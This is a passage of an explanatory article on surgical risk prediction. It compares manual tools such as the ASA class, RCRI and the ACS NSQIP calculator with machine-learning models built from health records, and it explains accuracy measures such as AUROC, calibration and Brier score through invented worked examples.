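# Surgical risk prediction: manual calculators such as NSQIP compared with machine-learning models

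## What is a surgical risk tool, and how is its accuracy measured?

A surgical risk tool estimates, before an operation, how likely a patient is to die or suffer a complication afterwards. The simplest tools are checklists that a doctor can add up without a computer. Others are web forms, and a newer group runs inside a hospital's computer system and takes its data from there. The best-known web form is the surgical risk calculator of the American College of Surgeons (ACS). The college built it from the registry of its National Surgical Quality Improvement Program (NSQIP), a database of operations for which trained reviewers collect the data. The NSQIP calculator gives the percentage chance of death and of a range of complications in the 30 days after surgery.

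Death after surgery is unlikely for most patients, but the total number of deaths is large. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026), a review of 190 machine-learning studies, cites estimates of more than 300 million surgical patients a year and 4.2 million deaths within 30 days of surgery in 2019. Risk also varies widely between patients. According to NICE, which sets care standards for the health service in England, high-risk patients make up 15% of people having surgery but have most of the preventable complications and deaths.

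### Who uses the estimate

Surgeons, anaesthetists and patients use risk estimates, often when discussing consent. The ACS's *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions* describes the calculator as a tool for surgeons to use with their patients, with a summary report for the patient to take home. A patient who knows that the risk of death is about 4%, and not just that "there are risks", can weigh that risk against living with the untreated condition.

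The estimate can also affect whether to operate at all. Ajitsaria, Eissa and Kerridge (2018) argue in *Risk Assessment* that the central question before surgery is "What should be done and how?" rather than what a surgeon is able to do. A frail patient might do better with a smaller operation, or with none. *Beyond high-risk*, an analysis of emergency abdominal surgery, argues that consent discussions with people at extreme risk should start from the patient's own priorities about length and quality of life.

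NICE, in *Perioperative care in adults* (2026), wants every adult's risk to be assessed with a validated tool as early as possible before surgery, so that staff can plan further checks and treat problems such as anaemia or diabetes first. It also warns that an estimate that is too low can leave a patient with too little monitoring, and one that is too high can make a team reluctant to operate.

Hospitals also use risk estimates to book intensive care. The Royal College of Surgeons of England, in *The high risk general surgical patient* (2018), defined high-risk patients as those with at least a 5% risk of dying, and called for them all to receive prompt care from consultants and a critical care bed. The college acknowledged that this threshold was relatively high and said it had chosen it because resources were short. *Development of a machine learning-derived model to predict unplanned ICU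 admissions* describes a newer tool for the same purpose, which its developers think could also be used to trigger extra preparation before surgery.

How often clinicians use a formal tool varies widely. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *Tenth Patient Report of the National Emergency Laparotomy Audit* (2025) covers 23,560 people who had emergency bowel surgery in England and Wales. Staff recorded a formal risk assessment before surgery for 81.3% of them, and 77.6% of the high-risk patients went straight to critical care afterwards. In the United States, *Documentation of individualized preoperative risk assessment* found both a risk figure and a named tool in the records of only 10 of 756 patients.

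### How the data get in, and how developers made the formula

Surgical risk tools differ in how the patient's data get into the tool and in how its developers derived the formula that turns those data into a risk. People often describe the choice between these tools as "rule-based versus machine learning", which conflates the two differences.

Some surgical risk tools require a person to look up each fact and type it in. Others automatically draw the values from the electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's digital store of diagnoses, test results, medicines, notes and procedures.

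Surgical risk tools often use two inputs, the CPT code and the ASA class. The CPT code is the US billing code that identifies a procedure, for example 27447 for a total knee replacement. The ASA class is an anaesthetist's grading of a patient's overall health, from I for a healthy person to V for someone who will probably die without the operation. Class VI is for organ donors after brain death. The American Society of Anesthesiologists created the scale in 1941 to describe patients' condition, not to predict outcomes, and two anaesthetists may grade the same patient differently. Even so, death rates are much higher in the higher classes. *Tools and scores for general and cardiovascular perioperative risk assessment* (De Moraes, Corrêa and colleagues, 2022) gives rates of 0.02% in class I, 1.41% in class III and 50.87% in class V.

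The simplest kind of formula is a points score. Experts can choose the items, as they partly did for the Detsky index of cardiac risk in 1986, or the items can come from data. The Revised Cardiac Risk Index (RCRI), from 1999, gives one point for each of six factors that were independently associated with major heart complications in the data used to develop it, with odds ratios between 1.9 and 3.0. Equal points make the index easy to use at the bedside, but they treat the weaker factors as if they mattered as much as the stronger ones.

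Logistic regression keeps the exact weights. It is a statistical method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Here each x is a fact about the patient, each b is a weight fitted by computer to past cases, and b₀ sets the starting level. Each risk factor multiplies the odds of death by an amount set by its weight. In a made-up example, a patient with no risk factors has odds of death of 1 to 99, or a 1% risk. If emergency surgery triples the odds, they become 3 to 99, or 2.9%. If the patient also has heart failure, which doubles the odds, they become 6 to 99, or 5.7%. Emergency surgery triples the odds for every patient, young or old, unless the developers add a term for the combination of emergency surgery and age.

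Gradient-boosted trees, a machine-learning method, find such combinations without anyone specifying them. A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether the patient is over 75 and, if so, whether the operation is an emergency. Each path through the questions ends in a number. One small tree predicts poorly, so the computer fits a second tree to the errors of the first, a third to the errors that remain, and so on, often for hundreds of rounds. The software then adds up the numbers from all the trees and converts the sum into a probability. The resulting model can capture curved relationships and interactions between inputs, but people can't read it the way they could read a list of weights.

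The table below places the main tools on both scales.

| Tool | How the data get in | How developers made the formula |
|---|---|---|
| RCRI | A clinician ticks six items | Statistical analysis chose the items; each counts one point |
| NSQIP calculator, earlier versions | A person types about twenty answers | Logistic regression |
| NSQIP calculator, after its move to machine learning | A person types about twenty answers | Gradient-boosted trees |
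| Record-based learned model | Software draws values from the EHR | Machine learning, often with boosted trees |

The NSQIP calculator has always been a statistical model rather than a set of rules, and it uses a small, fixed set of inputs. In *The Accuracy of the NSQIP Universal Surgical Risk Calculator* (2023), Cohen, Liu and colleagues at the American College of Surgeons report that the college had recently replaced logistic regression with extreme gradient boosting, a common version of boosted trees. Dong and colleagues still group the calculator with the RCRI as a tool that rests on linear or additive assumptions, but that description fits only the earlier versions.

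Users still have to type patient data into the calculator by hand, partly for legal reasons. ACS allows a health record system to open the calculator in a new browser window, but does not permit anyone to build it into the record or automate it in any way.

A "manual calculator" is any tool whose inputs a person enters by hand, whatever formula it uses. A "learned model" is one fitted by machine learning, and in surgery the term usually refers to models that take their inputs from the patient's record automatically. The current NSQIP calculator is a manual calculator with a machine-learned formula. When a record-based model predicts more accurately than the NSQIP calculator, the reason may be richer data or a better formula, and which it is may depend on the version of the calculator the researchers used.

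### Ranking patients: discrimination and the AUROC

A single patient's outcome cannot prove a prediction right or wrong. Someone with a 5% risk of death may die, since about 5 in 100 such patients are expected to. Researchers therefore judge tools on groups of patients whose outcomes they already know. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reviews 32 measures for doing this, only a few of which appear regularly in studies of surgery.

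Discrimination is how well a tool ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random patient with the outcome has a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

It is easy to work out by hand for a small group. In the invented example below, two patients died and three survived.

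| Patient | Outcome | Predicted risk of death | Same prediction, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Died | 20% | 40% |
| B | Died | 5% | 10% |
| C | Survived | 10% | 20% |
| D | Survived | 4% | 8% |
| E | Survived | 2% | 4% |

Matching each death with each survivor makes six pairs. Patient A has a higher prediction than C, D and E, so those three pairs are in the right order. Patient B is above D and E but below C, which makes two right and one wrong. Five of the six pairs are correct, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

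The AUROC depends on which patients are in the group as well as on the tool. Cohen and colleagues note that the NSQIP calculator's AUROC falls steadily as researchers narrow the test from all operations to general surgery, then to bowel surgery, then to a single type of bowel operation. One likely reason is that patients having the same operation are more alike, which makes them harder to rank by risk. A study of all surgery includes many pairs that are easy to rank, such as an aneurysm repair and a thyroid operation. A tool with an AUROC of 0.90 in one study is therefore not necessarily better than a tool with 0.80 in another, unless both studies tested similar patients.

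### Getting the percentages right: calibration and the Brier score

In the last column of the table, every prediction is twice as high. The order of the patients is the same, so five of the six pairs are still correct and the AUROC is still 0.83. But patient A's predicted risk of death is now 40% instead of 20%, which could easily change that patient's mind about surgery.

Calibration, which is how closely predicted percentages match observed frequencies, did change. Judging it takes far more than five patients. If 1,000 patients each have a predicted risk of 10% and 100 of them die, the tool is well calibrated for that group. Doubling the predictions to 20% would give a forecast of 200 deaths, twice as many as occurred.

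Real tools can rank patients well and still misestimate their risk. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model used before surgery to estimate how likely an ovarian tumour is to be cancerous. In an external validation, a test on patients whose data were not used to develop the model, its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted.

A tool can also be right on average but wrong at the extremes, with predictions too high for the sickest patients and too low for the healthiest. Van Calster and colleagues recommend checking this with a calibration plot, a graph of predicted risk against the observed rate across the whole range. Dong and colleagues found that only 39 of their 190 studies reported calibration. For most of these models, readers can learn something about how well the model separates patients, but not whether a predicted risk of 10% matches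 an observed rate of 10%.

The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the average squared difference between the prediction and what happened, counting death as 1 and survival as 0, so lower is better. For the five patients, the original predictions score 0.311 and the doubled ones 0.244. Doubling helps because two deaths among five patients is far more than the original predictions implied. Giving every patient the same 40% risk would score slightly better, at 0.240, even though it would not distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

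The Brier score also depends heavily on how common the outcome is. If 1% of patients die, a tool that gives every patient a 1% risk has a Brier score of about 0.01, which looks excellent even though the tool can't distinguish high-risk patients from low-risk ones. Brier scores are useful for comparing two tools on the same patients but are otherwise hard to interpret.

### Flagging patients when the outcome is rare

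Many decisions need a yes or a no. A hospital has to decide whether to book the intensive care bed, so it picks a cut-off and flags everyone at or above it. Three measures describe how well the flags work:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the tool flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it leaves unflagged.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome.

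With a cut-off of 5%, the original predictions flag patients A, B and C. Both patients who died are among them, so sensitivity is 100%. Specificity is 67% because two of the three survivors are unflagged, and positive predictive value is 67% because two of the three flagged patients died. At the same cut-off, the doubled predictions also flag patient D, which lowers specificity to 33% and positive predictive value to 50%. Poor calibration can therefore lead to worse decisions even when the ranking is unchanged, at least when the cut-off is a fixed percentage.

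The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarises a tool's sensitivity and specificity over every possible cut-off. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity. The AUROC does not measure positive predictive value, which can be low for rare outcomes even when the AUROC is high.

Death after surgery is usually rare. De Moraes and colleagues put average 30-day mortality after non-cardiac surgery between 0.8% and 1.8%. A tool with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% is strong, with an AUROC of roughly 0.93 if the scores of patients who die and patients who survive follow bell curves of equal width. If 100 of 10,000 patients die, this tool flags 80 of them, along with 10% of the 9,900 survivors, which is 990 people. Of the 1,070 flagged patients, 80 die, so the positive predictive value is 7.5%.

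Sensitivity is calculated only from the patients who died and specificity only from the survivors, so neither depends on the relative size of the two groups. Positive predictive value uses both groups, and with 99 survivors for every death, even a small error rate among survivors can produce more false alarms than there are deaths. Positive predictive value therefore also depends on the type of operation. In the data of Cohen and colleagues, 0.09% of patients died after thyroid removal and 11.84% after open repair of an abdominal aortic aneurysm. A tool with the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups would have a positive predictive value below 1% for the thyroid patients and about 52% for the aneurysm patients.

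A tool with a low positive predictive value can still be useful. In the example of 10,000 patients, the flagged group has a death rate more than thirty times that of the unflagged group. Whether that is good enough depends on what action the flag leads to. Van Calster and colleagues point out that choosing a cut-off implies a judgment about how many false alarms are acceptable for each true one. Acting at a 5% risk means accepting up to 19, which may be reasonable for an extra blood test but much less so for cancelling an operation. They recommend reporting net benefit, which is calculated by counting a tool's true alarms and subtracting its false ones, weighted according to the cut-off. They also reject the idea that any particular AUROC marks a tool as useful.

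For rare outcomes, some researchers prefer to report the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. Precision means positive predictive value and recall means sensitivity, and the curve plots one against the other at every cut-off. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the rate of the outcome, rather than the 0.5 it gives for AUROC, so AUPRCs for rare outcomes are often low. For example, Cohen and colleagues report an average AUPRC of 0.122 for the NSQIP calculator and an average AUROC of 0.698.

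Researchers disagree about whether the AUPRC is an improvement. Dong and colleagues consider it particularly informative for rare outcomes because it concentrates on the patients who have them. Van Calster and colleagues object that it has no clear interpretation, changes with the rate of the outcome and ignores patients whom a tool correctly identifies as low-risk. In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that the AUPRC is not generally better than the AUROC for rare outcomes, and that it can favour improvements for groups of patients in whom the outcome is more common. These objections seem persuasive, at least against using the AUPRC alone. It can still help compare two tools on the same patients, but an AUPRC of 0.12 for one operation and 0.30 for another may differ only because a higher proportion of patients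 die after the second.

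## How do the manual calculators turn a patient into a risk figure?

Manual tools range from a single judgement by an anaesthetist to a web form with a machine-learned formula. The review *Risk Stratification Tools for Major Surgery* (2013) divides them into risk scores, such as the ASA class and the RCRI, and prediction models, which calculate a probability from the individual patient's data. According to the review, the models may be more accurate but are more complex to use in everyday practice.

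An invented patient helps show how the tools differ. She is 76 and has bowel cancer that has not spread, and her surgeon plans to remove part of her colon. She had a heart attack four years ago, gets breathless on the stairs, and takes tablets for diabetes and high blood pressure. Her blood creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly, is 1.8 mg/dL, above the normal range.

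### ASA class

An anaesthetist assigns the ASA class by matching the patient's illnesses to a short description. Class II means mild systemic disease, class III means severe systemic disease, and class IV means severe disease that constantly threatens life. The American Society of Anesthesiologists also publishes examples, such as well-controlled diabetes for class II and poorly controlled diabetes for class III. The invented patient would probably be in class III because of her heart disease.

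In the figures that de Moraes and colleagues cite, 5% of class II patients had complications and 0.14% died, compared with 14% and 1.41% in class III. The death rate was therefore about ten times higher in class III, yet anaesthetists do not always agree on a patient's class. The society approved its examples in 2014 to help with this, and *Adding Examples to the ASA-Physical Status Classification Improves Correct Assignment to Patients* (2017) found that they did.

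The class describes only the patient, so the woman with bowel cancer would also be in class III before a cataract operation. According to the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *ASA Physical Status Classification System* (2014) and the society's 2026 statement, the class helps to estimate risk when anaesthetists combine it with factors such as frailty and the type of operation. Several larger calculators combine the ASA class with such factors, so their results depend partly on an anaesthetist's opinion.

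### The Revised Cardiac Risk Index

The RCRI replaces the overall judgement with six specific questions. A clinician gives one point for each "yes".

| Item | The invented patient | Points |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk operation (inside the abdomen or chest, or on a large blood vessel above the groin) | Bowel operation | 1 |
| Ischaemic heart disease | Heart attack four years ago | 1 |
| Heart failure | No diagnosis | 0 |
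| Past stroke or other disease of the brain's blood vessels | None | 0 |
| Diabetes treated with insulin | Takes tablets | 0 |
| Creatinine above 2 mg/dL | 1.8 mg/dL | 0 |

She has two points. To convert this to a percentage, the clinician looks up how often patients with two points had a major cardiac complication, which here means a heart attack, fluid on the lungs, cardiac arrest or complete heart block.

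The percentages come from *Derivation and Prospective Validation of a Simple Index for Prediction of Cardiac Risk* (Lee, Marcantonio and colleagues, 1999), a study of 4,315 patients aged 50 or over who had major planned operations other than heart surgery at a single teaching hospital. The study used 2,893 of these patients to find the six items and the rest to test them. In the test group, complications occurred in 0.4% of patients with no points, 0.9% with one, 7% with two and 11% with three or more.

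The invented patient's risk is therefore 7%. Without the heart attack it would be 0.9%, and if her doctor switched her from tablets to insulin it would be 11%, even if her health stayed the same. Her age and breathlessness don't affect the figure. De Moraes and colleagues list age, physical fitness and aortic stenosis (a narrowing of a heart valve) among the index's omissions. The group used to find the six items also included only 56 patients who had a major cardiac complication.

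De Moraes and colleagues report that the RCRI identifies people at low cardiac risk well but predicts overall mortality poorly, and that it is of limited use for emergencies and abdominal aortic aneurysm repairs. They also describe a later cardiac calculator, NSQIP MICA, which is based on more than 400,000 cases from the NSQIP registry and takes five inputs: age, ASA class, creatinine, type of operation, and whether the patient needs help with daily activities. In one study, the two tools gave different answers about whether a patient was at low risk in 30% of cases. This may partly be because they predict slightly different outcomes, but the choice of tool could still determine whether a patient has further heart tests or goes straight to surgery.

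### POSSUM and SORT

POSSUM, published in 1991, estimates the risk of death and complications from any cause. It combines a score for the patient's physical state with a six-item score for the severity of the operation, and a formula converts the two totals into a risk. Its developers used data from 1,372 patients who had surgery in Liverpool in 1988 and 1989. They wanted to compare hospitals' results fairly after surgery rather than to advise patients beforehand. Some of the operative items, such as blood loss, are only known once surgery is under way, so anyone using POSSUM before an operation has to guess them.

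POSSUM also predicts too many deaths, especially among low-risk patients. De Moraes and colleagues found that a revised version, P-POSSUM, was more accurate in several kinds of surgery.

SORT, the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool, is a newer British model that predicts the risk of death within 30 days of surgery. It needs no blood tests. The user enters the ASA class, the urgency and severity of the operation, the surgical specialty, whether the patient has cancer, and an age band. A logistic regression formula then converts these entries into a percentage risk.

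### Building the NSQIP calculator

Before 2013 the American College of Surgeons had separate calculators for a few operations, such as bowel and pancreas surgery. Extending that approach to the most common operations would have required more than 800 models, one for each of eight complications in about 100 groups of procedures. *Development and Evaluation of the Universal ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* (Bilimoria, Liu and colleagues, 2013) instead presents eight models, one per outcome, that work for almost any operation.

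The NSQIP calculator was built from the records of 1,414,006 patients who had surgery at 393 hospitals between January 2009 and June 2012. The records included 2,805 procedure codes, many of them rare. The calculator gave results only for the 1,557 codes with at least 25 cases, which still covered 99% of the patients.

The team chose 21 inputs in advance. Each had to predict outcomes, make sense to clinicians, and be something a surgeon would normally know before operating. The table groups the inputs and lists the possible answers for any that are not yes-or-no.

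| Group | Inputs in the 2013 model |
|---|---|
| Personal details | Age (under 65, 65–74, 75–84, 85 or over); sex; body mass index (six classes); smoking in the past year |
| General condition | ASA class (I–II, III, IV–V); ability to manage daily activities (independent, partly dependent, totally dependent) |
| Heart and lungs | High blood pressure needing medicine; previous cardiac event; recent heart failure; breathlessness; chronic obstructive lung disease; on a ventilator |
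| Kidneys, liver and diabetes | Dialysis; acute kidney failure; ascites (fluid in the abdomen); diabetes (none, tablets, insulin) |
| Other illness | Long-term steroid use; cancer that has spread; sepsis (none, early signs, sepsis, septic shock) |
| Operation | CPT code; emergency |

These categories are coarse. One age band includes patients of both 30 and 64, and the next starts at 65. Nearly half of the patients had high blood pressure needing medicine, and the model put them all in one category, however severe or well controlled it was. ASA classes IV and V share a category even though, in figures cited by de Moraes and colleagues, 11% of class IV patients and 51% of class V patients died. The invented patient's cancer counts as a "no" because it has not spread. Her creatinine has no field, and it would affect the result only if she had acute kidney failure or if the anaesthetist considered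 it when choosing her ASA class.

Most patients also have the same answers to most of the questions. In the 2013 data, 95% were independent in daily life, and more than 99% had no ascites, no recent heart failure and no ventilator support. So for a fairly healthy person, the result depends mostly on the operation, the age band and the ASA class.

ACS says that it leaves out laboratory values partly because the surgeon may not have them when discussing consent. Bilimoria and colleagues add that ten or fewer variables can provide most of the risk adjustment. Both points are reasonable, but blood results could still add information. ACS also advises users who do not know an answer to leave the field at its default, which is usually "No". The calculator then treats an unknown illness as absent, so its estimate will tend to be too low.

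### From a procedure code to a percentage

A yes-or-no input needs one weight, but the procedure code has thousands of possible values. Bilimoria and colleagues therefore first fitted a preliminary model that predicted each outcome from the procedure code alone. This gave every code a separate risk for each outcome, such as death or pneumonia. They then entered the code's risk for the relevant outcome into the main model as a single number, alongside the other inputs.

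The preliminary model also had to estimate risk for rare procedures. A procedure with 30 cases and no deaths has an observed death rate of zero, but its real risk is higher. The model was hierarchical, so it pulled the estimates for rare procedures towards the average for all procedures, and pulled harder when a procedure had fewer cases.

The main model works on log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If 2% of patients die after a procedure, the odds are 2 to 98 and the log-odds are −3.89. Adding on this scale is the same as multiplying the odds. The model's sum for death is:

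log-odds of death = fixed value + (weight × log-odds for the procedure) + contributions from the patient's answers

A procedure's death rate is weighted because it already reflects how ill the patients who usually have that procedure are. Adding the full rate and then the patient's own illnesses could count the same risk twice.

The table below applies this equation to the patient with bowel cancer. **All the numbers in it are invented**, including the 2% death rate for the procedure. Answers not shown, such as "not an emergency", contribute zero.

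| Step | Contribution | Running total | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | −2.20 | −2.20 | – |
| Procedure (0.8 × −3.89) | −3.11 | −5.31 | 0.5% |
| Age 75–84 | +0.80 | −4.51 | 1.1% |
| ASA class III | +0.80 | −3.71 | 2.4% |
| Breathlessness | +0.30 | −3.41 | 3.2% |
| Diabetes, tablets | +0.10 | −3.31 | 3.5% |
| High blood pressure | +0.05 | −3.26 | 3.7% |

The procedure sets a starting risk of 0.5%, the risk for a patient under 65 with none of the listed problems. Her answers add 2.05 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 7.8 and raises the risk to 3.7%.

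The same answers would raise her estimated risk much less before a minor operation. If the procedure's death rate were 0.1% instead of 2%, her starting risk would be 0.04% and her final risk about 0.3%. Her age and illnesses would still multiply the odds by 7.8, but they would add only 0.3 percentage points instead of 3.2.

### Accuracy in the 2013 study

Bilimoria and colleagues reported these results for the eight models. The last column gives the Brier score of a tool that assigns every patient the average risk.

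| Outcome within 30 days | Patients affected | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score using the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.3% | 0.944 | 0.011 | 0.0132 |
| Any complication | 9.0% | 0.816 | 0.069 | 0.0817 |
| Pneumonia | 1.2% | 0.870 | 0.011 | 0.0120 |
| Heart attack or cardiac arrest | 0.8% | 0.895 | 0.007 | 0.0075 |
| Surgical site infection | 3.6% | 0.817 | 0.032 | 0.0346 |
| Urinary tract infection | 1.5% | 0.806 | 0.014 | 0.0145 |
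| Blood clot in a vein | 0.9% | 0.819 | 0.009 | 0.0089 |
| Kidney failure | 0.6% | 0.903 | 0.006 | 0.0063 |

The ranking is very good for death and good for the other outcomes. On the Brier score, the model clearly beats the average for death and for any complication. For blood clots, the two scores are the same after rounding.

The figures in the table come from the same patients used to fit the models, which normally makes a model look better than it is. With so many patients, the effect is probably small. When the team fitted the models to two years of data and tested them on a third, they found no important differences.

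More importantly, the table mixes all kinds of surgery, which makes patients easier to rank. Among the 88,334 patients who had colon operations, the AUROC was still 0.914 for death, but it fell from 0.816 to 0.715 for any complication and from 0.817 to 0.649 for surgical site infection. Much of the calculator's ability to predict infections therefore seems to come from differences in risk between operations.

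The college's older colon calculator did slightly better than the universal model on these patients. Its AUROC was higher for all eight outcomes, by 0.005 to 0.022. One advantage of the colon calculator was that it included the reason for the operation. Among patients operated on for diverticulitis, an inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall, 1.3% died, compared with 25% of those operated on for a poor blood supply to the bowel. The universal model's mean predicted risk of death, calculated from the averages that Bilimoria and colleagues published, was about 2.2% for the diverticulitis patients and 22.5% for those with poor blood supply. Its other inputs, such as sepsis and emergency surgery, accounted for most of the difference between the two groups but not all of it.

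### The surgeon's adjustment

The calculator's 21 inputs cannot cover everything that might be wrong with a patient, so the surgeon can raise the estimate but not lower it. A surgeon adjustment score of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged. A score of 2 raises it by one standard deviation, and a score of 3 raises it by two. The standard deviation measures how widely predicted risk varies among patients having that operation. If the patient's predicted risk is already above the adjusted level, it stays the same.

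The steps can be very large. For one common colon operation, the average predicted risk of death was 1.2%, compared with 9.6% at one standard deviation above the average and 17.9% at two. A surgeon who thinks a patient's risk is somewhat higher than calculated cannot choose 2% or 3%.

Bilimoria and colleagues describe the adjustment as a move within the estimate's confidence interval, which seems wrong or at least loosely worded. A confidence interval shows how uncertain one patient's estimate is, whereas the standard deviation here shows how much patients differ from each other. The estimate for an average patient can be quite precise even when other patients having the same operation are much sicker.

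To test the adjustment, the team showed 10 case descriptions to 80 surgeons at the college's 2012 congress. The cases included illnesses or complicating factors that the calculator does not cover. Agreement ranged from 80% to 100%, but answers within one point of the most common one on a five-point scale also counted as agreement. The test measured only whether surgeons agreed with each other, and Bilimoria and colleagues acknowledge that they have no quantitative evidence that the adjusted risks are more accurate. They also acknowledge that the missing illnesses may already affect the estimate indirectly through the other inputs.

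### The calculator in 2026

According to the American College of Surgeons (ACS), its *NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator* uses 20 patient predictors and the procedure's CPT code to predict 19 outcomes within 30 days of surgery. The calculator is at version 4.0.4, and its parameters were last updated in April 2026.

Fourteen of the outcomes apply to surgery in general. Seven of these are much the same as in 2013, and the eighth outcome from that year, "any complication", now also counts returns to the operating room. The six additions are serious complications, sepsis, readmission, a return to the operating room, discharge to a nursing or rehabilitation facility, and length of stay. The other five outcomes are for particular operations, such as a leak where the surgeon has joined two ends of the colon. In *Enhancing the American College of Surgeons NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator*, Hornor, Ma and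 colleagues (2019) worked on a version for older patients, with six extra inputs and outcomes such as delirium. Delirium is not among the 19 outcomes that ACS lists now.

The inputs have changed little since 2013, mainly in that the list Cohen and colleagues gave in 2023 no longer includes a previous cardiac event. The heart attack that raised the invented patient's RCRI risk from 0.9% to 7% would therefore affect her NSQIP estimate only indirectly, mostly through her ASA class. The 2023 list also includes age and body mass index without bands, so the newer model may use more precise values for both.

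It is less clear which operations the current version is based on. The ACS "About" page still lists more than 5.0 million operations at 874 hospitals from 2016 to 2020, while the FAQ page gives an older total of 4.3 million. Neither page explains what changed in April 2026. The update may well have added newer cases, since Cohen said in 2016 that the college kept adding recent data to improve the predictions (*ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator Has Good Prediction Accuracy, Study Finds*, Infection Control Today).

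The type of formula is better documented. The live calculator very probably uses gradient-boosted trees, but the explicit evidence is from 2023 and not from the current version's own description. Cohen and colleagues reported the move to boosted trees that year. The college trained a model for each of the 14 general outcomes on 80% of 5,020,713 operations from 2016 to 2020, which matches the data on the "About" page. The page for version 4.0.4 does not name a method, and the frequently asked questions mention only "a statistical model".

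In the boosted-tree model, the procedure code still provides a risk score, along with a relative value unit, which US insurers use to set payment for the work a procedure involves. But the effect of each answer can now vary with the operation, so breathlessness might add more risk before lung surgery than before a hernia repair.

This flexibility weakens the case for separate calculators. Cohen and colleagues built separate models for six types of operation and compared them with the universal model. With the same inputs, the universal model had a slightly higher average AUROC (0.698 vs. 0.679). Adding information specific to the operation, such as the width of the pancreatic duct, only made the separate models perform about as well as the universal model.

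The universal model probably does better when deaths are rare because it can also learn from deaths after other operations. The registry had 30,535 thyroid operations, and fewer than 30 of the patients died. A model trained only on thyroid patients had an AUROC for death of 0.531, barely better than guessing, while the universal model reached 0.751. The college owns the calculator and has an interest in this result, but both kinds of model were tested on the same patients, and Cohen and colleagues call the universal model's advantage clinically negligible.

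### How hospitals collect the registry data

The predictions depend on the quality of the records, whatever the formula. Hospitals that join NSQIP pay an annual fee and must employ a dedicated surgical clinical reviewer. At the main hospital of Cook County Health, a public health system in Illinois, the reviewers are nurses who sample 40 operations every eight days, or roughly 1,800 a year (Cook County Health, 2024).

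The eight-day cycle prevents bias in case selection. If one cycle starts on a Monday, the next starts on a Tuesday, so over time operations from every day of the week have an equal chance of selection. According to the American College of Surgeons' *User Guide for the 2024 ACS NSQIP Participant Use Data File (PUF)* (2025), most hospitals also limit a few very common operations, such as groin hernia repair, to three cases each per cycle. Without the limit, these operations would take up much of the reviewers' time.

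For each selected patient, the reviewer enters more than 150 items from the medical record, though software can fill in some from the hospital's systems. An operations manual defines each item, so that "acute kidney failure", for instance, should mean the same thing in every hospital. Reviewers complete a training programme and must pass an exam every year.

They also have to find out what happened after the patient went home. The American College of Surgeons' *Hospital Participation Requirements for ACS NSQIP* call for complete follow-up at 30 days, through letters or phone calls to patients and searches of public death records. This is one of the registry's main advantages over billing data, which often include only complications that occur in hospital. Many other databases would not include an infection that appears at home on day 12.

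The college has auditors recheck a sample of the reviewers' records. They pick some at random and others because the combination of entries looks suspicious, such as five or more risk factors and no complications. *Toward Robust Information* (Shiloach, Frencher and colleagues, 2010) found that auditors and reviewers disagreed on 3.15% of entries in 2005 and 1.56% in 2008. The 2025 user guide gives an overall disagreement rate of about 2%. The college excludes hospitals with rates above 5% from the research file.

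The 2024 file contains 963,565 operations from 656 sites. It leaves out patients under 18, transplants and many trauma cases, and according to the user guide, the hospitals are not a statistically representative sample of the country. In 2013, participating hospitals made up about 10% of US hospitals but performed about 30% of the operations, so the calculator's figures reflect outcomes at larger hospitals more than at smaller ones.

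The registry also does not record preventive treatment. If surgeons routinely give blood thinners to patients who are likely to develop clots, fewer of those patients will have clots, and the calculator will show a lower risk than they would face untreated. A surgeon who skipped the blood thinner because of that low figure would be misreading it. The registry includes only people who had an operation, so a surgeon judged even its frailest patients fit enough for one. The calculator may therefore underestimate the risk for a patient whom most surgeons would have turned down.

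## What can a learned model read in the health record that a form leaves out?

The NSQIP calculator has no field for the invented bowel cancer patient's creatinine of 1.8 mg/dL. Her health record contains that result and probably several earlier ones. The table adds more invented details that a record might hold and shows how much of this information the calculator accepts.

| Kind of information | Her record | NSQIP calculator |
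|---|---|---|
| Laboratory values | Creatinine rose from 1.1 to 1.8 mg/dL in five months | No field, unless she has acute kidney failure |
| Medicines | Nine drugs, including a water tablet that she started last month | Only diabetes treatment, blood pressure medicine and steroids |
| Earlier admissions | Two in the past year, one for pneumonia | No field |
| Specialist visits | A heart clinic and a kidney clinic | No field |
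| Social circumstances | Lives alone, 60 miles from the hospital | No field |
| Free-text notes | Stops halfway up the stairs; her daughter now does the shopping | Breathlessness; three levels of independence |

A creatinine that has stayed at 1.8 mg/dL for years suggests stable kidney disease. If it has risen to 1.8 over five months, that suggests something is harming the patient's kidneys now, and doctors might delay surgery to find out what. A learned model can use this difference only if its developers preserve it. If they reduce the patient's results to the highest value and the average, those two numbers don't show whether creatinine was rising or falling.

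The number of inputs also varies widely between models. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Identify Patients* (Mahajan, Esper and colleagues, 2023) describes a University of Pittsburgh model that uses 3,067 inputs, while a team at UCLA cut its list from 58 to 32.

### MySurgeryRisk: from a year of records to a score

MySurgeryRisk, a system from the University of Florida, calculates risk from the health record without manual entry. Bihorac, Ozrazgat-Baslanti and colleagues built the first version (*MySurgeryRisk*, 2019) with data on 51,457 adults who had inpatient surgery at the university's hospital between 2000 and 2010, starting with 285 variables. Ren, Loftus and colleagues trained a later version on 52,117 operations and tested it on the next 22,300, performed between November 2018 and September 2020 (*Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic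 Health Record Data*, 2022).

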